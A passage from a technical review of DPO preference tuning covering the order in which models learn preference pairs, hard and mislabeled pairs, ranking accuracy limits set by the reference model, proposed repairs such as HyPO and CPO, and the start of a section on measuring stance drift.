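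The researchers followed 300 UltraFeedback pairs through 40 runs, training each of four models on ten subsets of the data. The models came from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the order was similar across models, data subsets and random seeds. The researchers compared runs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the pairs identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They published these correlations only as a heatmap. The coefficients they reported as numbers, all between 0.92 and 0.94, are for the correlation between each pair's average learned step and its average validation loss.

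Validation loss measures the same thing with less compute. The team split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and calculated the DPO loss on each pair in the other, then swapped the halves. Repeating this for three random splits gave six models, and the team averaged each pair's loss over the three that had not trained on it. We should expect some agreement with the learned step, since both measures come from the reward margin and averaging over runs removes much of the noise. Still, that agreement justifies using validation loss to rank tens of thousands of pairs, which the team did in all its later experiments.

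This definition assigns the last step of a run as the learned step for any pair whose margin is still below 0.4 at that point. The learned step therefore can't distinguish a pair learned at the end of the run from one never learned, a difference that matters when deciding whether to train longer.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found a similar order in a model that answers questions about images. They estimated each pair's difficulty from the scores that pretrained models gave the two responses, then split the held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B with DPO for one epoch. The harder groups had lower rewards than the easier ones throughout training, with little variation across three random seeds.

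Later training can weaken a model's preferences on pairs it learned early. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, a model trained first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness got worse on helpfulness, and its margins improved on only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. It declined most on the pairs it had been most confident about.

### Capacity and label errors

Gao and colleagues next trained models on pairs sorted from easiest to hardest. They measured how often the reward model ArmoRM rated each checkpoint's responses above GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2. With four models and two datasets, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs worked about as well in shuffled order as in sorted order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

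To test whether the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, researchers trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on Argilla-7k, a small dataset known for its quality, with the pairs sorted from easy to hard. They fitted a parabola to the win rate during training and took its peak as the best place to stop. Based on ten runs per size, the peak came after 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. Pairs that were easy for a smaller model were mostly easy for a larger one too, but a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with an order based on a 3-billion one than with its own.

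If small models lack the capacity to learn these pairs, longer training will not help. The experiment doesn't show this directly, since the runs lasted only one epoch. A larger model might also be less affected by wrong labels, which would move the peak in the same direction.

Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, but this is weak evidence against label errors, because flipping a whole block helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong to begin with, 70% would be wrong afterwards. The team ran this test on Argilla-7k, not on UltraFeedback, where the hard pairs did more damage and other researchers have found mislabeled examples. A more targeted correction flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B.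 These gains are small, but the method can find only the errors that ArmoRM's scores reveal.

Besides the World Cup pair, Gao and colleagues call another example "likely mislabeled." In it, the user asks for punctuation in a short title about a ferry trip. The rejected response only punctuates the title, while the chosen one adds a long paragraph about the scenery.

The examples also suggest that a pair can be learned late because it contradicts the rest of the data. In the three easiest pairs shown, the rejected response is written in giggling baby talk, and the chosen one answers plainly. In the World Cup pair, one of the three hardest, the chosen response is the gushing one. A model that has learned from many pairs to avoid this style will get that pair wrong, and more training on such pairs will increase its error. Here the label is probably a mistake, but a sincere preference that few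 people share would produce the same high loss, so validation loss alone can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Complex prompts and ambiguous preferences

Li, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *What Do LLMs Learn First?*, divided difficulty into two parts. Input complexity is meant to capture how hard the prompt is to understand. They sample ten responses to the prompt from the SFT model and calculate the perplexity of each under a separate model, Llama-2-7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is high for text the model finds unlikely. Input complexity is the standard deviation of the ten perplexities:

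$$\mathrm{IC}(x) = \mathrm{StdDev}\big[\mathrm{PPL}(y^{(1)}\mid x),\dots,\mathrm{PPL}(y^{(10)}\mid x)\big].$$

Output ambiguity depends on the ratings $s$ that GPT-4 gave the two responses:

$$\mathrm{OA}(y_w,y_l\mid x) = \frac{1}{|s(y_w)-s(y_l)| + 0.01}.$$

Output ambiguity is roughly the reciprocal of the gap between two responses' ratings. Ratings of 9 and 2 give an ambiguity of 0.14, ratings of 8 and 7.5 give 1.96, and a tie gives 100. It measures how close the responses are in judged quality, but not what they differ on.

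Input complexity correlated at 0.58 with people's difficulty ratings on 300 prompts, compared with 0.21 for prompt length. It also partly reflects how open-ended a prompt is, averaging 12.8 for reasoning and coding prompts, 9.7 for creative writing and 5.3 for simple factual questions. The two measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14 across UltraFeedback.

The team split each measure into thirds, giving nine cells with about 11% of the pairs in each. They trained Zephyr-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, in four orders: simple prompts first, clear preferences first, both together, and random. Each run had three stages of equal length. Starting with simple prompts did better by 8.2 points of win rate on complex prompts with clear preferences. Starting with clear preferences did better by 4.8 points on simple prompts with ambiguous preferences.

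They concluded that a model learns to understand complex prompts early in training and to make ambiguous choices more gradually. But comparing the four orders mostly shows how the models turned out, not what an ordinary run learns first. The published loss curves come only from the runs that began with simple prompts or clear preferences, so they partly reflect the sorting by difficulty. A curve from the random-order run would have been the natural test.

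The gradients are indirect evidence of learning order, because they show where in the network the updates land, and a skill stored in early layers need not develop early in training. For pairs with complex prompts, 65–68% of the gradient fell in the first 16 of the model's 32 layers, compared with only 32% for simple prompts with ambiguous preferences. Input complexity explained 72.3% of the variation in this share, and ambiguity explained 8.1%. The team also found that the loss is more sharply curved for complex prompts, and recommended introducing them cautiously because they can make training unstable. These findings are in tension with the claim that models master complex prompts quickly.

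Their training method, DECOPO, gives each kind of difficulty its own schedule. Both schedules have a pace $\lambda$ that starts at 1, and a pair enters training only when its ranks on complexity and ambiguity, each from 1 to 3, are no higher than the corresponding paces. At the end of each epoch, each pace rises according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(3,\ \lambda + 0.3\,(1+M)\big), \qquad M = \frac{1}{1+\text{average DPO loss}}.$$

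The mastery score $M$ for complexity comes from the pairs with the clearest preferences, and the score for ambiguity comes from the pairs with the simplest prompts. Training lasts three epochs.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO in random order | 35.8% | 7.08 |
| Simple prompts first | 36.9% | 7.15 |
| Clear preferences first | 38.6% | 7.32 |
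| Both together | 40.2% | 7.45 |
| DECOPO | 42.3% | 7.66 |
| Hardest half dropped, following Gao and colleagues | 38.1% | 7.28 |
| Hardest half dropped, then DECOPO | 43.1% | 7.72 |

The separate schedules account for only part of the 6.5-point gain over plain DPO, because the methods that order the pairs also replace the reference model whenever the trained model has moved too far from it. Without that step, DECOPO's MT-Bench score fell by 0.17. The fairer comparison is with the run that ordered pairs by both measures together, where the gain is 2.1 points. Sorting by ambiguity alone also helped more than sorting by complexity alone, so the scores don't particularly support the idea that prompt understanding has to come first.

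The strongest claim for that idea is Li and colleagues' report that the pace for complexity rose from 1.0 to 2.4 in the first 30% of training, while the pace for ambiguity rose slowly and caught up later. They say this pattern emerged from the model's own progress, but their update rule can't produce it. The first update comes at the end of the first epoch, a third of the way through training, and each update adds only 0.3 to 0.6 because $M$ lies between 0 and 1.

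| Epoch | Highest possible pace | Largest possible share of pairs in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 11% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 44% |

After 30% of training, both paces should still be exactly 1.0. By the same rule, the most complex third and the most ambiguous third of the data would never enter training. The appendices don't explain this. One of them warns that a step size below 0.2 "effectively discards hard data samples", but according to the rule, a step size of 0.3 also discards them.

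Other results suggest that the schedule used was faster than the one described. Corrupting 30% of the labels among highly ambiguous pairs lowered DECOPO's MT-Bench score from 7.66 to 7.29, which would be very unlikely if training never used those pairs. DECOPO also took 5% longer to train than DPO on the full dataset, though under the stated rule it would process less than a quarter as many pairs. The benchmark gains may well be real, but the reported paces are not good evidence that models learn ambiguous preferences after clearer ones.

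### Pairs with small rating gaps

Pang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with different rating gaps. This tests ambiguity more directly, because each model had the same number of pairs. As the gap shrank, Llama-3-8B learned more slowly, ranked fewer pairs correctly and scored lower on AlpacaEval 2. A run of fixed length therefore gets less from close pairs, but the experiment can't show whether a longer run would have made up the difference.

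Pang and colleagues blame the poor results on DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, sorted from largest to smallest. It then uses SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, MixDPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 9.4% under plain DPO to 14.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 5.1% to 7.7%. MixDPO did worse than plain DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where Llama-3-8B's win rate was 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with plain DPO.

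These results do not show that the model learned the fine distinctions in the close pairs. SFT uses only the chosen response, not the rejected one. Many of the pairs may also have had no preference to teach. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the minimum nonzero difference between ratings, which would make every pair below it a tie, and the examples they print are all ties. In one, both responses are rated 8 and replace a word in a sentence with "INFUSE", differing only in whether ideas go "into" or "to" a brainstorming session.

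Two further tests suggest that MixDPO works only within narrow limits. Raising the threshold to 1.5 moved about half the pairs to SFT, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference tuning. This could mean that pairs with moderate gaps are useful as comparisons, or that a long SFT stage at the end overwrites what the model learned from DPO. The other test swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that DPO used the ties and SFT used the pairs with slightly larger gaps. The win rate was 8.7%, lower than plain DPO's, which suggests that the method's success depends on keeping ties out of DPO.

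In one of the tied pairs, a user asks, "How have you been?" In the chosen response, the assistant explains that it is an AI without human feelings and offers to help. In the rejected response, it says it is doing well. Both responses are rated 7, yet they differ on whether an AI should present itself as having a life like a person's. Sorting by rating gap puts this pair with those whose responses differ only by a preposition.

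None of these studies sorted pairs by the values they express, and the standard datasets they used contain little contrast in values. Gao and colleagues' examples of hard pairs involve arithmetic, translation, punctuation and style. The experiments support the claim that models learn pairs in a stable order, from easy to hard, but provide no direct evidence that the late pairs are the ones that teach values.

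The measures of difficulty are also inconsistent. Rating gaps hardly distinguished Gao and colleagues' easy pairs from their hard ones, but Pang and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between the rating gap and validation loss, which they take as support for using ratings. Read literally, a positive correlation would mean that pairs with larger gaps are harder. Results based on one measure may therefore not apply to pairs that are hard by another.

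### Dropping, delaying or keeping the hard pairs

The main evidence for dropping hard pairs comes from Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues built on their findings. It trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, from easy to hard. Its length-controlled win rate was 27.1% for Mistral-7B and 24.9% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO on all the pairs. Keeping too few pairs also hurt performance, since the model then saw only the simplest ones. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found a similar effect for prompts. DPO on the hardest quarter of prompts gave lower win rates than DPO on random samples of the same size from the rest.

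Pang and colleagues found no such gain in length-controlled win rate. Selective DPO raised Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but its length-controlled win rate was 8.9%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.1% to 3.9%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, which could explain the rise in the raw win rate. The two teams also used different judges.

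Gou and Nguyen (2024) reported in *Mixed Preference Optimization* that DPO does better without the hard pairs. They sampled two responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and called a pair easy if a reward model's scores for the two responses differed by more than 2. DPO on the 20,000 easy pairs reached an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 on all 80,000. Adding the other 60,000 pairs therefore brought no benefit by this measure, though the difference is tiny and the same reward model both sorted the pairs and scored the results.

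PPO gave better results when trained on all the prompts than on either part alone. PPO samples new responses as the model changes, so two similar early responses don't limit what it can learn from a prompt. Gou and Nguyen therefore used DPO on the easy pairs first, then PPO on the remaining prompts, which had been little use to DPO. This gave a reward of 2.80, compared with 2.51 for PPO alone and 2.32 with the two stages reversed.

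The strongest challenge to dropping hard pairs comes from Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They kept only the hardest 10% of pairs, those with the smallest reward margins when calculated with a Llama 3 model that had already been through DPO. They then used these pairs to train a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT only, and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

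| Dataset | All pairs | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | 10% chosen by the Gao baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% |

The hardest tenth matched or beat the full dataset every time. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that hard pairs do harm, especially since the method first selects the pairs with the most negative margins, where an aligned model disagrees with the label. Mislabeled pairs should therefore be among the first selected. The comparison with Gao and colleagues is less informative, because their method was designed to keep about half the data and because Qi and colleagues describe it as using reward-model uncertainty, while the original paper uses validation loss.

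Qi and colleagues explain their result by the larger gradient that DPO gives to pairs with small margins. However, the margins come from the model that selected the data. In the model being trained, every pair starts with a margin of zero and the same weight, so the explanation holds only if the same pairs turn out to be hard for both models. The random samples also suggest that AlpacaEval 2 may be insensitive to most of what models learn from these datasets. Training on a random tenth of the pairs kept the win rate within 1.5 points of the full dataset's, and on Skywork the win rate was higher.

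When the same team trained reward models on the hardest tenth of the Skywork data, accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 68.9% to 77.9%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. It seems that close pairs can teach fine distinctions in conversation but can't replace the other pairs.

Qiu and colleagues keep every pair but give harder ones more influence. They multiply each pair's beta by a factor that is larger for easy pairs, which holds the model closer to the reference model on those pairs. Rewards for the easy groups then grew more slowly, and the total reward gap between the easiest and hardest groups over the run was smaller, though the hardest groups still had the lowest rewards.

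These experiments don't show what a model loses when training stops early, because dropping hard pairs isn't the same as stopping early. In an ordinary shuffled run, the model trains on both easy and hard pairs from the first step. It learns mostly from the easy ones, but wrong labels also affect its updates. Selective DPO removes those updates altogether, so its gains can't be attributed to a shorter run. Stopping early has the same effect as dropping the hard pairs only when the pairs are sorted from easy to hard.

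Dropping difficult pairs can also remove skills that a chat benchmark doesn't measure. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, even though Selective DPO had raised its length-controlled win rate to 27.1%. They attribute the fall in maths scores partly to the missing maths pairs and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%. Pang and colleagues measured a much smaller loss, with 28.5% for Selective DPO and 30.5% for DPO, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

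## Wrong rankings that DPO rarely corrects

The learned step and validation loss both depend on the reward margin, so a model can do well on both and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model favoured the rejected response. Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities of the two responses directly, and DPO often changes it very little.

### Ranking accuracy before and after tuning

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports the ranking accuracy of publicly available models on 1,000 pairs from each of six datasets. The preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, mostly ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. The clear exception was Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a dataset so easy that even GPT-2 ranked 66% of its pairs correctly.

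For Zephyr-7B and Tülu-2-7B, the team tested the model both before and after DPO.

| Dataset | Model | Whole response, before → after | Per token, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | Zephyr | 46.2% → 46.5% | 49.5% → 50.9% |
| HH-RLHF (test) | Tülu 2 | 46.7% → 46.1% | 51.8% → 51.4% |
| SHP (test) | Zephyr | 23.5% → 23.4% | 43.9% → 42.5% |
| SHP (test) | Tülu 2 | 23.4% → 23.4% | 44.4% → 45.3% |
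| Alpaca Farm | Zephyr | 41.5% → 42.1% | 54.5% → 54.3% |
| Alpaca Farm | Tülu 2 | 41.9% → 42.1% | 53.2% → 53.4% |

DPO moved none of these figures by more than 1.4 points. The whole-response figures are all worse than guessing, and length is a likely reason. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, and the chosen response is usually the longer one. For example, if the rejected response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and the chosen one has 150 tokens with an average of −0.9, the chosen response is more probable per token. But its total log-probability is −135 against −100, so the pair counts as wrong. Averaging per token removes this penalty, but Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample text from the averaged probabilities.

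### Five epochs on HH-RLHF

These models may never have trained on those pairs, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO themselves. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B for five epochs and Llama 2 7B for one, all on HH-RLHF with three random seeds each, and tracked the models' rankings of 1,000 training pairs.

In the Pythia run, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. But training loss had fallen steadily, mostly because margins widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly, though margins also grew on pairs whose ranking stayed wrong. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only well past the point of lowest validation loss, which most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached at the end of the first epoch.

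Stopping early therefore leaves many training pairs wrongly ranked, but the missed corrections may not matter much. A model can memorise training pairs over several epochs, and validation loss was rising while these corrections were made, so there is little reason to expect them to carry over to new pairs.

A second epoch can still help on other tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), researchers used DPO to train Qwen3-8B to predict which of two responses containing advertising people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. In one condition, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 36.5% to 46.6% in the first epoch and to 54.4% in the second, then levelled off just below 56%. In the other, it rose from 40.3% to 47.9% in the first epoch, then by only about three more points. These figures aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' because the model had to predict one of three outcomes rather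 than rank two responses.

### The loss needed to correct a ranking

The loss can fall a long way before a ranking changes. Write $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and $\ell_\theta(y)$ for the log-probabilities that the reference model and the trained model give to a response $y$. The reference model's error on a pair, $c$, and the trained model's preference for the chosen response, $d$, are then

$$c = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w), \qquad d = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l).$$

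Both are in nats, the units of natural-log probability. A positive $c$ means that the reference model favours the rejected response. The reward margin is $\beta(d + c)$, so the DPO loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(d + c)\big).$$

The ranking is correct when $d \ge 0$, which is the same as a margin of at least $\beta c$. Because the loss always falls as the margin rises, this gives Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1: the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

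$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

With a beta of 0.1, the required loss depends on the reference error as follows.

| Reference error $c$ | Loss needed to correct the ranking | Weight of the pair at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Correcting a 5-nat error requires only a moderate fall from the starting loss of 0.693. For a 50-nat error, the loss must fall to about a hundredth of its starting value, and by then the pair has almost no influence on the update. The 35-nat error in the length example above requires a loss of 0.030. Lowering beta to 0.01 would raise the required loss for a 50-nat error to 0.474, but the model would still have to shift the log-probability gap by 50 nats.

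Chen and colleagues plotted each pair's loss at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss against the reference model's error on that pair. Most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. The pairs with the largest errors were much longer than the easy pairs, which generally had less ambiguous labels.

DPO can therefore fail to correct the ranking of two answers that clearly differ in quality. A pair can have a large reference error simply because the better answer is much longer. Two answers of equal length that share most of their wording tend to have similar probabilities, so a small shift can change their order. The two answers about the polluting factory could be easier to re-rank than a thorough answer and a lazy one.

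### What a perfect run would still get wrong

Theorem 4.1 gives the loss at which a ranking changes, but not whether the objective favours going that far. This depends on how strongly people agree. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the chosen response, and write $m$ for the reward margin. Averaged over the raters, the loss is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - \alpha$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = \alpha$, or $m = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Substituting $m = \beta(d + c)$ gives the trained model's preference at the optimum:

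$$d^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - c.$$

This is Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 in logarithmic form. It also holds for RLHF with an accurate reward model, because under the Bradley–Terry model $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ is the difference in reward. The optimum ranks the pair correctly only if the first term is larger than the reference error.

| Raters who prefer the chosen response | Largest reference error overcome, beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
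|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.40 nats | 4.0 nats |
| 60% | 4.05 nats | 40.5 nats |
| 75% | 10.99 nats | 109.9 nats |
| 90% | 21.97 nats | 219.7 nats |

Together, the two theorems show whether a wrong ranking remains because training stopped too soon or because the objective's optimum preserves it. For example, two pairs might each have a reference error of 10 nats, with a beta of 0.1. If raters split 60:40 on the first pair, $d^*$ is −5.95, so even a perfect run still favours the rejected response. If they split 90:10 on the second pair, $d^*$ is 11.97, so a run that leaves it misranked has not reached the optimum, and more training could help.

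The objective therefore leaves out contested preferences that go against the reference model's habits. A subtle distinction isn't necessarily contested. If nearly everyone prefers the answer that treats harm to people downstream as a reason to act, the objective supports a large correction even if the two answers differ only slightly.

Most preference datasets record only one label per pair. DPO's loss treats that label as unanimous agreement, which Chen and colleagues warn against. With $\alpha$ equal to 1, the best margin is infinite, and a model with enough capacity could eventually correct any ranking by memorising the labels. But the best margin becomes finite when the model has to treat similar pairs alike. If the labels in a group of similar pairs split 60/40, the best single margin for the group is again 0.405, enough to overcome about 4 nats.

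The theorem also let Chen and colleagues estimate the ranking accuracy of a perfectly trained model. They used Alpaca Farm, where four people rated each pair, and tried betas from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the estimates ranged from 90% to 100%, far above its measured 42%. The 90% estimate is hard to reconcile with the formula. At a beta of 10, even a unanimous vote, which they entered as 99.9%, overcomes only 0.7 nats, so about half of all pairs would need a reference error smaller than that. The data also can't represent a 60:40 preference, because four raters who don't tie must split 3:1 or 4:0. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, although the measured accuracies are sound.

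IPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed target gain for every pair, has a similar limit. Its loss is zero when each pair has shifted by exactly $1/(2\tau)$ nats, where $\tau$ plays the role of beta. At $\tau = 0.1$ that shift is 5 nats, so any pair the reference model misranks by more than 5 nats stays misranked even at zero loss.

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) treats DPO's optimum as the result of an election among responses. If the reference model gives every response the same probability, the optimum ranks them by Borda count at any beta. In a Borda count, each voter gives a response one point for every response ranked below it. If the reference probabilities are uneven, a response can win more points than another and still end up less probable.

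### Does the reference model break the link with RLHF?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on the same limit in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the reward difference divided by beta exceeds the reference error on every pair. Otherwise, they say, DPO can settle on a model that has improved on the reference model but still prefers the rejected response.

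Their condition identifies the pairs that RLHF's optimum would rank wrongly, but it doesn't show where DPO and RLHF differ. If the training data reflect the true shares of raters who prefer each response, both methods have the same optimum, including on pairs where that optimum ranks the rejected response higher. If each pair has a single label, DPO pushes the margin towards infinity while RLHF stops at a finite value, whether or not the condition holds.

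Yang and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct violates the condition on 45.5% of pairs at a beta of 0.1. That figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The average correction from reward was only 0.20 nats, against a standard deviation of 46.69 nats in the reference model's log-probability gap. At this beta, 0.20 nats corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5% to 49.5%. A preference of 75% to 25% would give a correction of 11 nats. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs that the reference model misranks, and may overstate how many a perfect run would leave misranked.

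### When the model cannot fit every preference

A wrong ranking can also persist because the model can't satisfy all the preferences at once. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, and a single parameter $\theta$. The model gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability lowers B's. Training starts at $\theta = 0$. B is the best response, with a true reward of 3, compared with 2 for A and 1 for C.

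Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. People usually prefer A, and DPO raises $\theta$ to about $1/\beta$ to match, which is about 0.1 when $\beta$ is 10.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 |
| DPO, mostly comparing A with C | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.017 |

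In one example, DPO makes the best response the least likely one, even with accurate labels, unlimited data and exact optimisation. Stopping early would only limit the damage. If most comparisons were between responses A and B instead, DPO would reach almost the same result as RLHF, so the outcome depends on the mix of comparisons as well as the labels. The example shows only that this can happen. The analysis applies when beta is large enough to keep the model close to its starting point, but practitioners typically use betas of 0.1 or less.

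Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the reward of each training response. The offsets account for the parts of the reward that the model can't express, and a penalty pushes them towards values that wouldn't change RLHF's solution. They trained models on UltraFeedback and measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests skills such as factuality and following precise instructions. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 14% of its starting value under DPO and by 32% under AuxDPO. With Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered it by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

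DPO did much better when the training pairs also came from RewardBench 2, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on held-out pairs by 56% of its starting value. DPO can therefore correct many wrong rankings when the training data closely match the test, and the small changes that Chen and colleagues found do not hold for all training data.

### Changing how much the reference model counts

Other repairs change the reference model's role in the loss. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the fading gradient on misranked pairs "premature satisfaction." In their example, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats and training has cut that margin to 1. At a beta of 1, the pair's weight has already dropped to 0.12. At the more usual 0.1, it would be 0.45, so the effect is serious only when the reference error is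 large relative to $1/\beta$.

A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues used a Llama-3-8B reference model that had already been through another form of preference tuning, and it still misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on every pair it misranks. The loss on such a pair becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta d)$, so the pair's weight stays above one half until the ranking is correct. On all other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO.

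After one epoch of training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO, so HyPO still left about 40% of pairs misranked. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the wrong ranking.

Yang and colleagues' method, CPO, requires a larger margin on every pair, and the increase depends on the reference model's probabilities for the two responses. To test it, they worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then ran preference tuning on the rest. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15.5% to 17.2% with DPO and 24.3% to 27.6% with CPO. Under both methods, many pairs first improved relative to the reference model but were still ranked wrongly. CPO then corrected most of them, while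 DPO left many just short of the correct ranking.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *FocalPO*, reducing the weight of pairs that the model gets wrong. They cite Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects these pairs, and conclude that training should concentrate on pairs the model can already rank. But FocalPO weights each pair by its reward margin, which starts at zero whatever the reference model prefers. It therefore reduces the weight of pairs on which the model has shifted towards the rejected response during training. Many of the pairs that Chen and colleagues counted as wrong are not in this group, because their margins were positive.

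Liu and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to pairs with negative margins, but this did worse than DPO. The comparison with FocalPO is uneven because the two methods change the loss by very different amounts. FocalPO multiplies the loss by $p^{0.05}$, where $p$ is the probability that the margin implies for the chosen response, while the alternative multiplies it by $1-p$. At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5, so the first factor is 0.97 and the second is 0.5.

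HyPO and FocalPO make nearly opposite changes to DPO, yet both teams report higher win rates, as do Yang and colleagues for CPO. All three teams tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate with DPO | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| HyPO (Yuan and colleagues) | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| CPO (Yang and colleagues) | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| FocalPO (Liu and colleagues) | 48.2% | 54.7% |

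The DPO baselines differ between papers by more than any method's gain over DPO. Yang and colleagues' DPO model scored 25.1% and Liu and colleagues' scored 48.2%, although both papers used the same preference dataset. HyPO's score also depends on a better reference model and an extra fixed margin, without which it kept about half of its average gain over DPO. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same idea, DPO with the reference model's negative gaps set to zero. It scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge.

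Win rates only indirectly test whether these methods correct rankings. Ranking accuracy concerns two fixed responses that the model may never write itself, so a model could rank such pairs very well and still write poor text. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Their training experiments also used only one dataset and models that are now several generations old. The later studies used newer models, but none with more than 12 billion parameters.

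## When a model's values are set

DPO often leaves a model's ranking of two stored responses unchanged, but that ranking doesn't determine what the model will write when someone asks for its view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' answers to such questions during training and concluded that SFT sets most of the stances a model expresses, and that preference tuning on standard datasets rarely changes them. If they are right, stopping preference tuning early affects a model's values less than it might seem, because the model either has those values already or could not have learned them from the comparisons in those datasets.

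### Measuring a change of stance

The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues turned statements into questions, grouped them by topic and kept 11 topics on which people's values differ, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. They then removed questions that involved no conflict of values and drew 50 at random from each topic, 550 in all.

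At each checkpoint, the model writes five answers to every question. GPT-4o reads each answer and gives a probability to each of three stances on the topic: support, neutral and oppose. The average over all the answers on topic $T$ is $v_t(T)_s$, the probability that checkpoint $t$ expresses stance $s$. Drift magnitude is the change in this probability between two checkpoints, usually the start and end of a training stage:

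$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

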